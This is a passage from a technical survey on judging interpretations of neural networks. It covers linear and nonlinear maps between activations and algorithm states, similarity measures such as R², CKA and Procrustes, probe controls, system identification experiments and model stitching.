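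KL divergence misses these differences because it gives almost no weight to improbable tokens, while the linear relation in the proof depends on the log-probabilities of all tokens. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. If the root mean square difference between two models' logits is small enough, their last layers must be close to linearly related. KL divergence also bounds the logit difference, but only weakly. The squared difference is at most the KL divergence times $4(\ln \tau)^2/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the lowest probability that either model gives any token. With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ is at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million.

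An interpretation can itself be a network trained to imitate another, but imitating the outputs well does not guarantee that even the last layers will match linearly. In an image experiment, a student network trained in the usual way, on KL divergence, lost attributes that a linear probe could read from its teacher. A student trained to match logits preserved them much better.

### Earlier layers

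*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the theory to earlier layers, proving that their activations are nearly determined up to rigid transformations (rotations, reflections and shifts). The main condition is that the network does not stretch or shrink small distances by more than certain factors. The paper acknowledges that this is difficult to test, but cites evidence that common training techniques push networks towards meeting it.

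Another argument starts from the fact that a transformer's attention and output head read activations through linear maps. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) prove that any feature such a map can decode must occupy the same subspace in every context. If the map computes $w^\top h$, only the component of $h$ along $w$ can affect the result, and $w$ is the same in every context.

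The proof is sound, but it assumes that the features are linearly decodable, which is most of what one would like to know. A transformer's MLP layers also read the residual stream, and they can use quantities that no linear map can extract. In the same paper, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output head with an MLP. The MLP head reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. The linear probe succeeded in some runs, exactly those in which the network arranged its number embeddings in a circle. A linear reader therefore constrains what comes before it, but a linear map may fail to recover a state that only an MLP uses.

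Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, asks when two systems with the same behaviour must update their states in the same way. A transducer is a system with hidden states that receives an action at each step and emits an observation with some probability. In a linear transducer the state is a vector, with starting value $\xi$. Each pair $\sigma$ of an action and an observation multiplies it by a matrix $M_\sigma$, and a linear function $\lambda$ turns the final state into the probability of the whole sequence of observations. A linear map $L$ reduces one such system to another, with starting state $\xi'$, matrices $N_\sigma$ and readout $\lambda'$, if

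$$L\xi = \xi', \qquad L M_\sigma = N_\sigma L, \qquad \lambda' L = \lambda.$$

The middle equation is the commuting condition, with the same translation map before and after the step.

Every linear transducer with a given behaviour reduces in this way to a smallest one, and any two smallest ones differ only by an invertible linear map. If a network were a linear transducer and the interpretation were the smallest version of it, the interpretation's activations would be linearly recoverable from the network's.

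Cifuentes then shows that the result tolerates small errors. If a linear transducer of finite dimension can produce a behaviour, the smallest linear transducers for sufficiently similar behaviours map onto the smallest one for that behaviour, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. No similar result holds for ordinary transducers, whose states are separate items with probabilities of moving between them, because some behaviours have ordinary implementations so different that no approximate map of this kind relates them. The theorem is therefore a good reason to expect linear relations if networks represent the world by linear transducers. Cifuentes suspects that they might, but knows of no experiment that has found a linear transducer inside a modern network.

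### Equal outputs with different hidden layers

Two small linear networks can both output $a$ on every input but have different hidden layers. One hidden layer contains only $a$. The other contains $a$ and $b$, but $b$ has zero weight in the output. A linear map recovers the smaller hidden layer perfectly from the larger one. In the other direction, the best linear prediction of $b$ has an R² of 0.

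*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives formulas for all weights that solve a task as well as possible in two-layer linear networks, where the output is $W_2 W_1 x$. Many of these networks pass irrelevant parts of the input into the hidden layer and cancel them afterwards, which allows almost any arrangement of hidden activations. In one solution to a task about a hierarchy of items, the hidden activations formed the outline of an elephant. But if the weights are as small as possible, the hidden activations are unique up to rotations and reflections.

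They then moved networks at random through the space of perfect solutions and used linear regression to predict one hidden layer from another. R² depended mostly on which kinds of solutions they compared, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. Prediction was worst from a small-weight network to one that carried irrelevant information. It was good in the opposite direction, even when the networks computed different functions. A hidden layer that retains the whole input can linearly predict any hidden layer that is a linear function of that input, even if the two networks compute different outputs from it. So a false interpretation can also pass this test.

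How often training produces such networks is a separate question. Braun and colleagues show that robustness to noise in the weights favours hidden layers that are unique up to rotation, but robustness to noise in the inputs and accuracy on new data do not. They trained a ReLU network on handwritten digits from small initial weights, and its activations reflected the task. They had to run a separate optimisation to make 1,024 of its activations form a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted class for any training image.

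Their other ReLU examples add duplicate neurons or neurons with no outgoing weight, which leaves the function exactly the same. The identifiability theorem for ReLU networks has to exclude these arrangements. A trained network probably contains some neurons that are nearly duplicates or have almost no outgoing weight, but ordinary training seems unlikely to produce an elephant. An interpretation is also usually smaller than the network, so recovering its states from the network's activations is easier than the reverse.

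A linear relation can fail even between networks that have learned similar things. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, trained copies of an image network that differed only in their random seed. They recorded each layer before and after its activation function, here softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Before the function, the copies' activations were close to linearly related at every layer. After it, the linear relation was only moderate in the intermediate layers, but it recovered at the next layer's linear step. If one copy's values are linear mixtures of another's, applying a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately breaks the linear relation. Recording before the activation function, or in the residual stream, avoids this particular problem.

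### Circles and products

Transformers that learn modular arithmetic often place numbers on a circle, so that addition becomes rotation. Suppose a network represents the day of the week this way, as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ with seven equally spaced angles, while the interpretation stores it as a number from 0 to 6. The network's activations fully determine the day, but the best linear map from the circle to the number has an R² of only 0.66, because the number jumps from 6 back to 0 between neighbouring points. If the interpretation stored the day as a cosine and a sine instead, R² would be 1. The result of a linear test therefore depends partly on how a person encoded the interpretation's variables.

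For the toy network with activations $(a+b,\ a-b)$, suppose that an interpretation claims this layer has already computed the product $ab$. Over the four inputs, the product takes the values $1, -1, -1, 1$, while the first coordinate takes the values $2, 0, 0, -2$ and the second $0, 2, -2, 0$. Neither coordinate has any correlation with the product, so a linear map gets an R² of 0. But since $a^2 = b^2 = 1$, squaring the first coordinate gives

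$$(a+b)^2 = 2 + 2ab, \qquad \text{so} \qquad ab = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b)^2 - 1.$$

A map that can square its inputs recovers the product exactly. The network has only added and subtracted, so the multiplication happens in the map.

Researchers studying a network trained on the board game Othello could at first recover the board only with nonlinear probes, which they trained to tell black pieces from white. Neel Nanda later found that linear probes work well if they are trained to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's. If "mine" and "theirs" are coded as $+1$ and $-1$, and black to move and white to move are also coded as $+1$ and $-1$, then the colour of a piece is the product of the two values. The nonlinear probes could compute this product, so they succeeded even with variables that the network did not use. The failure of the linear probes suggested that better variables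 existed.

Sometimes a network solves a task without computing the interpretation's variable. With two kinds of symbol, coded as $+1$ and $-1$, the hierarchical equality task is to decide whether $ab \cdot cd = 1$. The obvious algorithm computes $ab$ and $cd$ first, but a network could instead add all four numbers and answer False when the sum is $2$ or $-2$, which is correct for every input. The sum doesn't determine $ab$, since $1, 1, -1, -1$ and $1, -1, 1, -1$ both add up to 0 but differ in $ab$. The test should therefore fail to recover $ab$. However, if the network also keeps the four inputs in its activation, as a residual stream easily might, a flexible map can compute $ab$ from them and make it look as if the network uses the obvious algorithm.

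### Any algorithm can match any network

If there is no limit on the map, recovery is trivial, because an activation that determines the input also determines every state of every interpretation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, with such a map, interventions also fail to separate true interpretations from false ones, even though they test what the network does with its states.

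Their setting uses an invertible map at each layer, which turns the activation into a new vector with a separate block of coordinates for each variable of the algorithm. In an interchange intervention, one swaps a block, maps the vector back and lets the network finish. The algorithm passes if the network's output always matches the algorithm's output under the same replacement. The theorem states that for any algorithm and any network there is a map that achieves this, given five assumptions:

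- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer. Sutter and colleagues show that this is almost surely true of transformers at initialisation, if one ignores rounding.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
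- The network solves the task.

The replacement values must also be ones that real inputs can produce. These assumptions indicate how such a map can pass the test even if the network does not implement the algorithm. The map can recover the input from the activation, then compute the algorithm's variables from the input. After a replacement, it can output an activation that makes the network give the required answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting. The experiments matter because the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited sample.

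They compared three kinds of map: a selection of individual neurons, a rotation (allowing reflections), and an invertible neural network of adjustable size. They trained the maps by distributed alignment search, which adjusts a map until replacements have the effects the algorithm predicts. They scored each map by its interchange intervention accuracy on held-out examples.

One network was a three-layer MLP that solved hierarchical equality with over 99% accuracy. When the map was a rotation, the score for the obvious algorithm dropped substantially at the third layer, which seems to show where the network stops keeping the two comparisons separate. When the map was a neural network, the score was almost perfect at every layer, so it no longer showed where this happens. The most complex map scored over 80% even on an MLP with random weights.

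The language model experiments used indirect object identification. A typical prompt introduces Juana and Kristi, describes Kristi giving something away, and stops before the recipient's name, which should be Juana. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learned the task.

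When the map was a neural network, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every size perfectly, even though these models had learned nothing and so did not meet the theorem's assumption that the network solves the task. For the largest model, an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every stage of training, although the model only began to solve the task around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score later in training. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

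In practice, however, a flexible map does not fit everything, and what it fits depends on its size and training data as well as on the network under study. When the training and test prompts used different names, the flexible map scored poorly, so it had apparently learned something about particular names instead of the general pattern. For hierarchical equality, an algorithm that copies the first item to its internal variable scored about 50% with every kind of map. The theorem implies that a perfect map should exist, and Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure to a map network that was too small.

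### Choosing how much flexibility to allow

In the toy network, the account "this layer holds $a$ and $b$" is true, and "this layer holds $ab$" is false. A map limited to one coordinate per state recovers the true account only partly, and a map that can square its inputs recovers both accounts. Linear maps recover only the true account here, but they fail to recover a correct account in the day-of-the-week example. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because a narrow class of maps misses some true correspondences, a wide class allows false ones, and they see no principled way to decide how complex the maps may be.

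They find it intuitive that the rotations' scores support linear maps, since the scores followed the model's learning, but say they cannot justify this intuition formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. Whichever class of maps one chooses, it helps to test on a different kind of input from those used to fit the map, such as new names. Such tests cannot settle the matter alone, because the squaring map in the toy example works on every possible input.

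Thobani and colleagues, who face the same dilemma in comparing artificial networks with brains, propose finding the right class of maps by experiment. They reason that the brains of two mice differ in detail but presumably work in the same way, so a comparison between a mouse and a model should allow only maps as flexible as those needed to predict one mouse's neural activity from another's. They define the inter-animal transform class as the smallest set of functions that maps responses between members of a population as accurately as possible. A candidate model must then match the animals under this class in both directions, from model to animal and from animal to model.

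They tried the idea first on their population of image networks with different random seeds. Since the activations were linearly related only before the softplus function, they undid the function, applied a linear map and reapplied it:

$$\hat r' = \sigma(W\sigma^{-1}(r) + c),$$

where $\sigma$ is softplus, $r$ is one network's activation and $\hat r'$ is the prediction for the other's. This predicted new activations substantially better than ridge regression. A seven-layer MLP fitted to a million examples did not do much better, so the extra flexibility appears to have been unnecessary.

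A good class should also keep different layers apart. For each layer of each network, let $d_{\text{same}}$ be its average dissimilarity to the same layer in other networks and $d_{\text{other}}$ its average dissimilarity to different layers. The measure of specificity is the average of

$$\frac{d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{same}}}{\max(d_{\text{other}}, d_{\text{same}})}.$$

The softplus-based map scored higher than both ridge regression and the strictest method, which pairs individual neurons. Pairing neurons failed to identify the same layer in different networks. The most flexible class, the seven-layer MLP, lost specificity because it made different layers look alike. Thobani and colleagues report that their approach also combined accurate prediction with high specificity on recordings from mice and humans, where they could only approximate the activation function.

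This is a good answer to the dilemma when comparing two trained networks. A researcher can create the population by training the same architecture with several seeds, then check whether linear maps relate its members before using them on anything else. In a population of toy networks that each store some invertible mixture of $a$ and $b$, linear maps would be enough to relate the members. The class would therefore exclude squaring, and the false claim about $ab$ would fail.

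The proposal has gaps, though. Taken literally, the smallest set of functions for a finite population contains just one fitted map for each ordered pair of members, which is useless for a new model. In practice, Thobani and colleagues compare a few familiar classes of functions. They also have to assume that the members of the population work alike. If half the seeds learned one algorithm and half another, requiring accurate maps between all of them would tend to make the class too wide.

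The larger difficulty is that a program or causal model does not belong to any population of trained networks. If every network in the population put the days of the week on a circle, linear maps would relate them all, but a correct interpretation that numbers the days from 0 to 6 would still fail. The method therefore protects against accepting false interpretations better than against rejecting true ones. Calibrating the class of maps for programs would require networks whose algorithms are already known. Tracr can compile such networks, but it keeps each variable in its own orthogonal subspace, so a class estimated from them would probably be too narrow for networks that learned from data.

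## Judging the fit: scores, baselines and controls

Fitting a map from the chosen class usually produces a single score, such as an R² of 0.9. Whether 0.9 is good depends on how the score adds up the errors and on what the same kind of map would score if the interpretation were false.

### R² and normalised error

For variable $j$ of the interpretation, let $z_{ij}$ be the true value on input $i$, $\hat z_{ij}$ the map's prediction and $\bar z_j$ the variable's mean. Then

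$$R^2_j = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (z_{ij}-\hat z_{ij})^2}{\sum_i (z_{ij}-\bar z_j)^2}.$$

A perfect map scores 1 and a map that always predicts the mean scores 0. On new data a map can do worse than the mean and score below 0. The fraction by itself is the normalised mean squared error, so each score can be computed from the other. This is no longer true if one divides the squared error by the sum of $z_{ij}^2$ instead. For a variable that is 2 half of the time and 4 otherwise, predicting 3 every time gives an R² of 0, but a normalised error of only 0.1 by the second formula.

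To get one number for all variables, one can add up the errors and the variances separately before dividing:

$$R^2_{\text{pooled}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j\sum_i (z_{ij}-\hat z_{ij})^2}{\sum_j\sum_i (z_{ij}-\bar z_j)^2}.$$

This equals the average of the separate $R^2_j$, weighted by each variable's variance.

Either score can be high on the samples used for fitting because there are too few of them. With the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small and 1,000 samples, a map fitted to pure noise has an expected R² of about 0.77 on those samples and about −3.3 on new ones.

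Held-out data exposes that failure, but it doesn't show when a high pooled R² hides a variable that the map fails to recover. For example, a program that checks whether brackets balance might keep a depth count with a variance of 9, and a flag that switches from 0 to 1 if a bracket closes before any has opened. If the flag is 1 on a tenth of the tokens, its variance is 0.09, about 1% of the total. A map that recovers the depth perfectly and always predicts 0.1 for the flag therefore has a pooled R² of 0.99. Yet without the flag, the program would accept an unbalanced string such as ")(", because the depth ends at zero.

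Averaging the two R² values with equal weight gives 0.5, which at least shows that something is wrong. For a program or causal model, reporting each variable's R² is better still. Equal weights make less sense when the target is another network's activation, because rotating the target changes each coordinate's R², and usually their average, but not the pooled R².

### Features that take up most of the variance

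Trained networks have the same imbalance. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small MLP trained to output two independent binary features, one a linear function of the input and the other highly nonlinear. It got both right on held-out inputs, and its final layer read both in the same way. Yet the linear feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the nonlinear one about 5%.

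A forward map from that layer to the two features should recover both, since the network's final layer decodes both linearly. The imbalance matters for the reverse map, and whenever the interpretation is itself a trained network. An interpretation with only the easy feature would explain about ten times as much of the activation as one with only the hard feature, though each feature accounts for half of what the network does.

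Comparisons between networks have the same problem. Lampinen and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, which compares two networks by how similar each one's activations are for every pair of inputs. A network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained on only the easy feature, and very different from one trained on only the hard feature. Networks trained on several hard features even looked less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs.

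Part of the explanation is that networks learn simple features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap without closing it. Networks can also compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that no linear map can convert into one another, so its variance spreads over more directions and differs more from network to network. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the original experiments, concludes that if brains have the same bias, explaining most of the variance in their activity may not be much of an achievement, because the most complex signals could lie in the part that regression tends to miss.

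Giving every direction equal weight would not fix this. Only two dimensions of the small network's last hidden layer can affect its output, so most of the directions that gained weight would be irrelevant.

### Whether the scale of a direction should count

Ordinary least squares is unaffected by the scale of the network's coordinates. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that a measure of similarity between networks should take this scale into account. Gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions, and networks trained from different seeds end up with similar directions of greatest variance. A measure that is unaffected by every invertible linear change gives the same score to two networks that match only in their highest-variance directions as to two that match only in their lowest. Such a measure is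 also useless when activations have at least as many coordinates as there are data rows, because it then gives the same result for any activations of full rank. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalisation, a common rescaling step, is an invertible linear change that alters a network's behaviour.

The alternative that Kornblith and colleagues propose is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For centred activations its linear form is

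$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Z) = \frac{\lVert Z^\top X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\,\lVert Z^\top Z\rVert}.$$

Rotations and an overall scale factor leave CKA unchanged, but stretching a single direction changes it. For the toy network with activation $(a+b,\ a-b)$ and states $(a,b)$, CKA is 1. If the network stores $(a-b)/10$ as its second coordinate instead, CKA falls to 0.71, while least squares still recovers both states perfectly.

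To test similarity measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network and looked for each layer's most similar layer in the other copies. Linear CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and canonical correlation at most 10.6%. Avitan and Golan (2025) point out in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* that Kornblith and colleagues did not cross-validate the regressions, so overfitting may explain part of regression's low score.

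The score does not depend on the scale of the network's activations. This is mostly an advantage for testing an interpretation, because the next layer can multiply a small coordinate by ten as easily as a linear map can. But if the map can read a state only from directions with almost no variance, the result deserves some suspicion. Deleting those directions and refitting the map shows whether the score depends on them.

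Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether similarity measures respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that do not (specificity). To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components, the directions of an activation ranked by variance, from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual distance between two training seeds. With CKA, the change became detectable only after they had deleted 97% of the components, by which point the accuracy of a linear probe for sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%. With a weighted form of canonical correlation, the change became detectable at about 55%, but this measure failed on specificity because it placed the seventh layers of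 two BERT models with different seeds further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

The orthogonal Procrustes distance, which is the distance left after the best rotation, did reasonably well on both counts. Ding and colleagues then ranked networks by their measured distance from a reference and compared the ranking with differences in accuracy. Procrustes was the most consistent, though the averages for language models were close (0.58, against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for weighted canonical correlation). No measure worked well for BERT models that differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, where the highest rank correlation with accuracy on unusual test inputs was 0.24. According to Ding and colleagues, the earlier failures occurred because CKA depends almost entirely on the largest directions, while canonical correlation gives tiny directions too much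 weight. They did not test regression R², which weights directions by variance in the target but not in the source.

Larger benchmarks have not shown any one measure to be the best overall. *ReSi* (2024) covers 14 architectures trained on seven datasets of images, text and graphs. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) uses ReSi to compare a new family of measures with 24 older ones, and says that the performance of such measures depends heavily on the task. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) judges measures by whether they separate networks with different architectures or training methods, and reports that combining several measures separates the networks better.

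### Controls for a high score

A high R² on held-out inputs shows that the map generalizes, but the relationship it captures may have little to do with the interpretation. Several easy comparisons can reveal this.

One is to shuffle the pairing, so that each activation goes with the state from some other input, and refit. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probed language models for geography, repeated this ten times and reported

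$$1 - \frac{\text{error on the real pairing}}{\text{error on the shuffled pairing}}.$$

With unpenalised least squares and squared error, a shortage of data inflates both errors by about the same factor, so the factor cancels in their ratio. The ratio score therefore estimates how well a map fitted on unlimited data would do, while held-out R² measures how well the actual map does. In the example with 768 coordinates and 1,000 samples, a relation that explains 77% of the variance would give a ratio score of about 0.77 and a held-out R² of about 0.

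A map that uses only position in the string will beat a complete shuffle, because bracket depth usually varies with position. Shuffling only among states at the same position fixes this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of thought will succeed. Patching succeeds more often at early positions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat the shuffled ones by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, so they use information beyond position.

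Checking whether a probe has memorised its labels requires a different control. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and trained probes to predict it. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones. For parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better real accuracy than its second, but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

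*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can explain success on random labels. An activation that encodes the identity of its word already contains what is needed to look up the word's random label. The paper's own method, which probes a model through a prompt, reached 74% on random tags. This made it look unselective, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The random-label control is most useful for states that depend only on the current token. If a map recovers a random function of the token as well as it recovers the interpretation's state, the token's embedding is enough to explain the state's recovery.

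Li and colleagues require that no comparably simple function of the input yields the state, which can be checked by fitting the same map from the raw input. $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ in the hierarchical equality task meet this condition, so a linear map can recover them only after some nonlinear computation.

But training may not be responsible for that. With the toy inputs $a$ and $b$, the neurons $\max(0,\,a+b)$ and $\max(0,\,-a-b)$ add up to 2 when $a=b$ and to 0 otherwise, so subtracting 1 from their sum gives the product $ab$. A linear map can almost always recover $ab$ from a dozen ReLU neurons with random weights. The researcher should therefore repeat the fit on an untrained copy of the network. If the copy scores as high as the trained network, the recovery is not evidence that training produced the state. The trained network may still use the state, since later layers can use something that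 random weights happened to supply.

When the score drops on a new kind of input, refitting the map on those inputs can show why. If the refitted map succeeds, the old one probably relied on variables that coincided in the original data. If it also fails, the network may not represent the state on those inputs, and it is worth checking whether the network still solves the task.

When the interpretation is another trained network, even a correct one will not reach a score of 1, because two training runs of the same architecture do not predict each other perfectly. The score between two such runs can serve as a ceiling. If the runs score 0.8, then 0.75 is a good result for the interpretation. If they score only 0.3, a low score is weak evidence against it. Reaching the ceiling is not conclusive, because, as Lampinen and colleagues note, the ceiling leaves out any important feature that the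 two runs compute in linearly unrelated ways. Their networks trained on easy features would have exceeded the ceiling set by those trained on hard ones, even though they could not do the hard tasks.

### Trying the test on networks with known answers

A rival interpretation can pass all of these controls. If two incompatible interpretations of a network both score 0.95, the score gives no reason to prefer either. Even when one scores higher, it is unclear how often the higher-scoring interpretation is correct. Finding out requires running the test on networks whose correct interpretation is known.

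Neuroscientists have this problem too, because they rank artificial networks as models of the brain by how well a linear map from each network's activations predicts the activity of recorded neurons. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, noticed that very different networks score almost the same. The standard deviation of scores across networks was below 0.03 in three of the four areas of macaque visual cortex they examined. Either the networks were equally good models or the method could not tell them apart. To find out which, they replaced the brain recordings with activations from known networks.

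The six candidates were three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), a recurrent network (CORnet-S), a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which has neither convolution nor attention. Each target had the same architecture as one candidate but a different training seed, except that the two Mixers were identical. Han and colleagues sampled 3,000 units from each target layer, showed all networks 3,200 images of synthetic objects and fitted ridge regressions from every candidate layer to predict the responses of those units. A candidate's score was its best layer's median correlation between predicted and actual responses on held-out images.

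The right architecture had the highest score for most target layers, but not for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. One error matched ResNet18 with CORnet-S, which would have led a researcher to infer recurrent connections that ResNet18 doesn't have. In other cases the right architecture scored highest, but not by a statistically significant margin. These problems arose under unusually good conditions, with no measurement noise and the correct answer among the candidates.

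CKA ranked the right architecture first for every target, though some wrong ones scored nearly as high. The margin grew when Han and colleagues used all the target's units instead of a sample. To see what else helped, they computed an index, which was the difference between the right candidate's score and the average score of the wrong ones, divided by the sum of the two. The index rose with depth, and it was higher for photographs and synthetic objects than for images of texture and noise. The texture set had only 135 images, against about 3,000 in each of the others, which may explain some of the difference. Photographs collected from the web worked as well as the kind of images the networks had been trained on, and often better.

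CKA lost its advantage when Han and colleagues left each target's own architecture out of the candidates. They compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers as models of three further targets. Regression showed no significant difference between the two classes for 10 target layers, and CKA showed none for 15. Having no exact match among the candidates is closer to the situation in interpretability research, where the proposed account is nearly always a simplification. They also found that AlexNet predicts the brain about as well as it predicts another AlexNet, so further gains in such scores may not identify better models. They suggest, among other things, designing inputs on which the candidates disagree.

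Avitan and Golan repeated the exercise with realistic noise. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements of which of three pictures is the odd one out, then used each fitted model to simulate new judgements. They tested how well all 20 models predicted these judgements on new images, through a freshly fitted linear map. Even with 4.2 million simulated judgements for fitting, the model that had generated the data predicted best less than 80% of the time, and with 100,000 it did so less than half the time. Reducing every model to 500 dimensions did not help. More flexible maps predicted human judgements better but identified the generating model less often.

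These failure rates do not apply to activations, which have no such noise and contain far more information per input than a three-way choice. Researchers can still use the same method before trusting a score to decide between two interpretations. They can build a small network that implements each interpretation, for example by compiling it, and check that the test picks the right one for each network.

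### What different patterns of scores allow one to conclude

All scores in the table come from held-out inputs unless a row mentions the fitting rows.

| Pattern | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| High on the fitting rows, near or below 0 on new inputs | The map overfitted. The result is not evidence for or against the interpretation. |
| High on familiar inputs, low on a new kind | The map may rely on variables that coincided during fitting, or the network may not represent the state on the new inputs. Refitting helps to tell which. |
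| High pooled R², but low for one variable | The scores support only the variables that the map recovers. |
| No better than a shuffle within the same position or token | The map reads position or token identity. |
| Equally high from the raw input | The network need not have computed the state. |
| Equally high from an untrained copy | The recovery is no evidence that training produced the state. |
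| Equally high for a rival interpretation | The score cannot decide between them. Inputs on which their states differ, or interventions, might. |
| High from network to interpretation, low in reverse | The states are present, but much of the activation's variance lies outside the interpretation. |
| Low, although two training runs predict each other well | The interpretation is probably wrong at this layer, or encodes its variables in an unsuitable form. |
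| Low, and two training runs predict each other poorly | A linear map is a poor test at this layer, so the low score settles little. |
| High, and clearly above every control and rival | The state is linearly recoverable at this layer, and training probably put it there. Whether the network uses it remains open. |

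## Running one network on activations translated from the other

A translation map with a held-out R² of 0.95 leaves 5% of the variance unexplained, and R² doesn't measure how much that error affects the network's output. Later layers may amplify the error or be unaffected by it. Stitching tests this directly by running the rest of one network on the activation translated from the other.

### The stitched network and its reference points

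Call the network that supplies the activation the sender, $f$, and the network that finishes the computation the receiver, $g$. Write $f_{\le i}$ for the sender's layers up to layer $i$, and $g_{>j}$ for the receiver's layers after layer $j$. With a translation map $T$ between them, the stitched network is

$$S(x) = g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big).$$

The weights of both networks stay fixed, and only $T$ is new. In a transformer, $T$ acts on each token's activation separately. In a convolutional image network, where each layer computes a grid of vectors, $T$ usually applies the same linear map at every position, an operation called a 1×1 convolution.

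Since $S$ is a working network, a researcher can measure its loss on held-out data. For language models this is the cross-entropy, the average of minus the log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token. The main reference is the receiver's own loss, because a perfect translation would reproduce the receiver's outputs exactly. The sender's own loss is useful too, since a weak sender may lack information that the receiver normally has. At the other extreme, the researcher can replace every translated activation with the receiver's mean activation, which removes all information about the input. Some people combine these numbers into the fraction of the loss recovered:

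$$\frac{L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{stitched}}}{L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{receiver}}}.$$

This fraction can make a poor result look good. If the receiver's loss is 2.5 and the mean activation gives 7.5, a stitched loss of 3.0 recovers 90% of the difference. But the stitched network then gives the correct token about 40% less probability than the receiver does, on a geometric average. Reporting the losses themselves is better. Reporting how often $S$ and $g$ give the same answer also helps, because two networks can be equally accurate but make different mistakes.

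### Early experiments on image classifiers

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015, joining the first layers of one image classifier to the last layers of another. According to the summary in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021), many of the hybrids came close to the accuracy of the original networks. Stitching at early layers sometimes worked even when the network supplying the first layers had learned a different task.

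In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak adapted stitching to compare networks. They froze both halves of the stitched network and trained only a 1×1 convolution between them on the task. This method could join even a transformer and a residual network. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical drop in accuracy in such experiments at 0–10%.

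Csiszárik and colleagues, working independently in the same year, compared two ways of fitting the map. Direct matching fits it to reproduce the receiver's activations, by minimising the average of

$$\lVert T(f_{\le i}(x)) - g_{\le j}(x) \rVert^2.$$

This is the regression that the earlier scores measure, and it needs no labels. Task loss matching instead minimises the average of

$$\mathcal{L}\big(g_{>j}(T(f_{\le i}(x))),\ y\big),$$

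where $y$ is the correct answer and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss on the task. The receiver's own activations do not appear in this formula at all. Csiszárik and colleagues actually used the receiver's output probabilities as $y$, and report that the true labels gave highly correlated results.

They stitched pairs of networks with the same architecture but different initial weights, always at the same layer in both. The architectures were a ten-layer convolutional network and ResNet-20, both trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and Inception V1, trained to label faces. With task loss matching, the stitched ResNet-20 networks were nearly as accurate as the receiver at most layers. The worst result, after the first convolutional layer, was 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers but very poorly at several others. With no map, the cross-entropy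 for ResNet-20 was 4.7, about twice that of uniform guessing among ten classes, so the activations did need translating.

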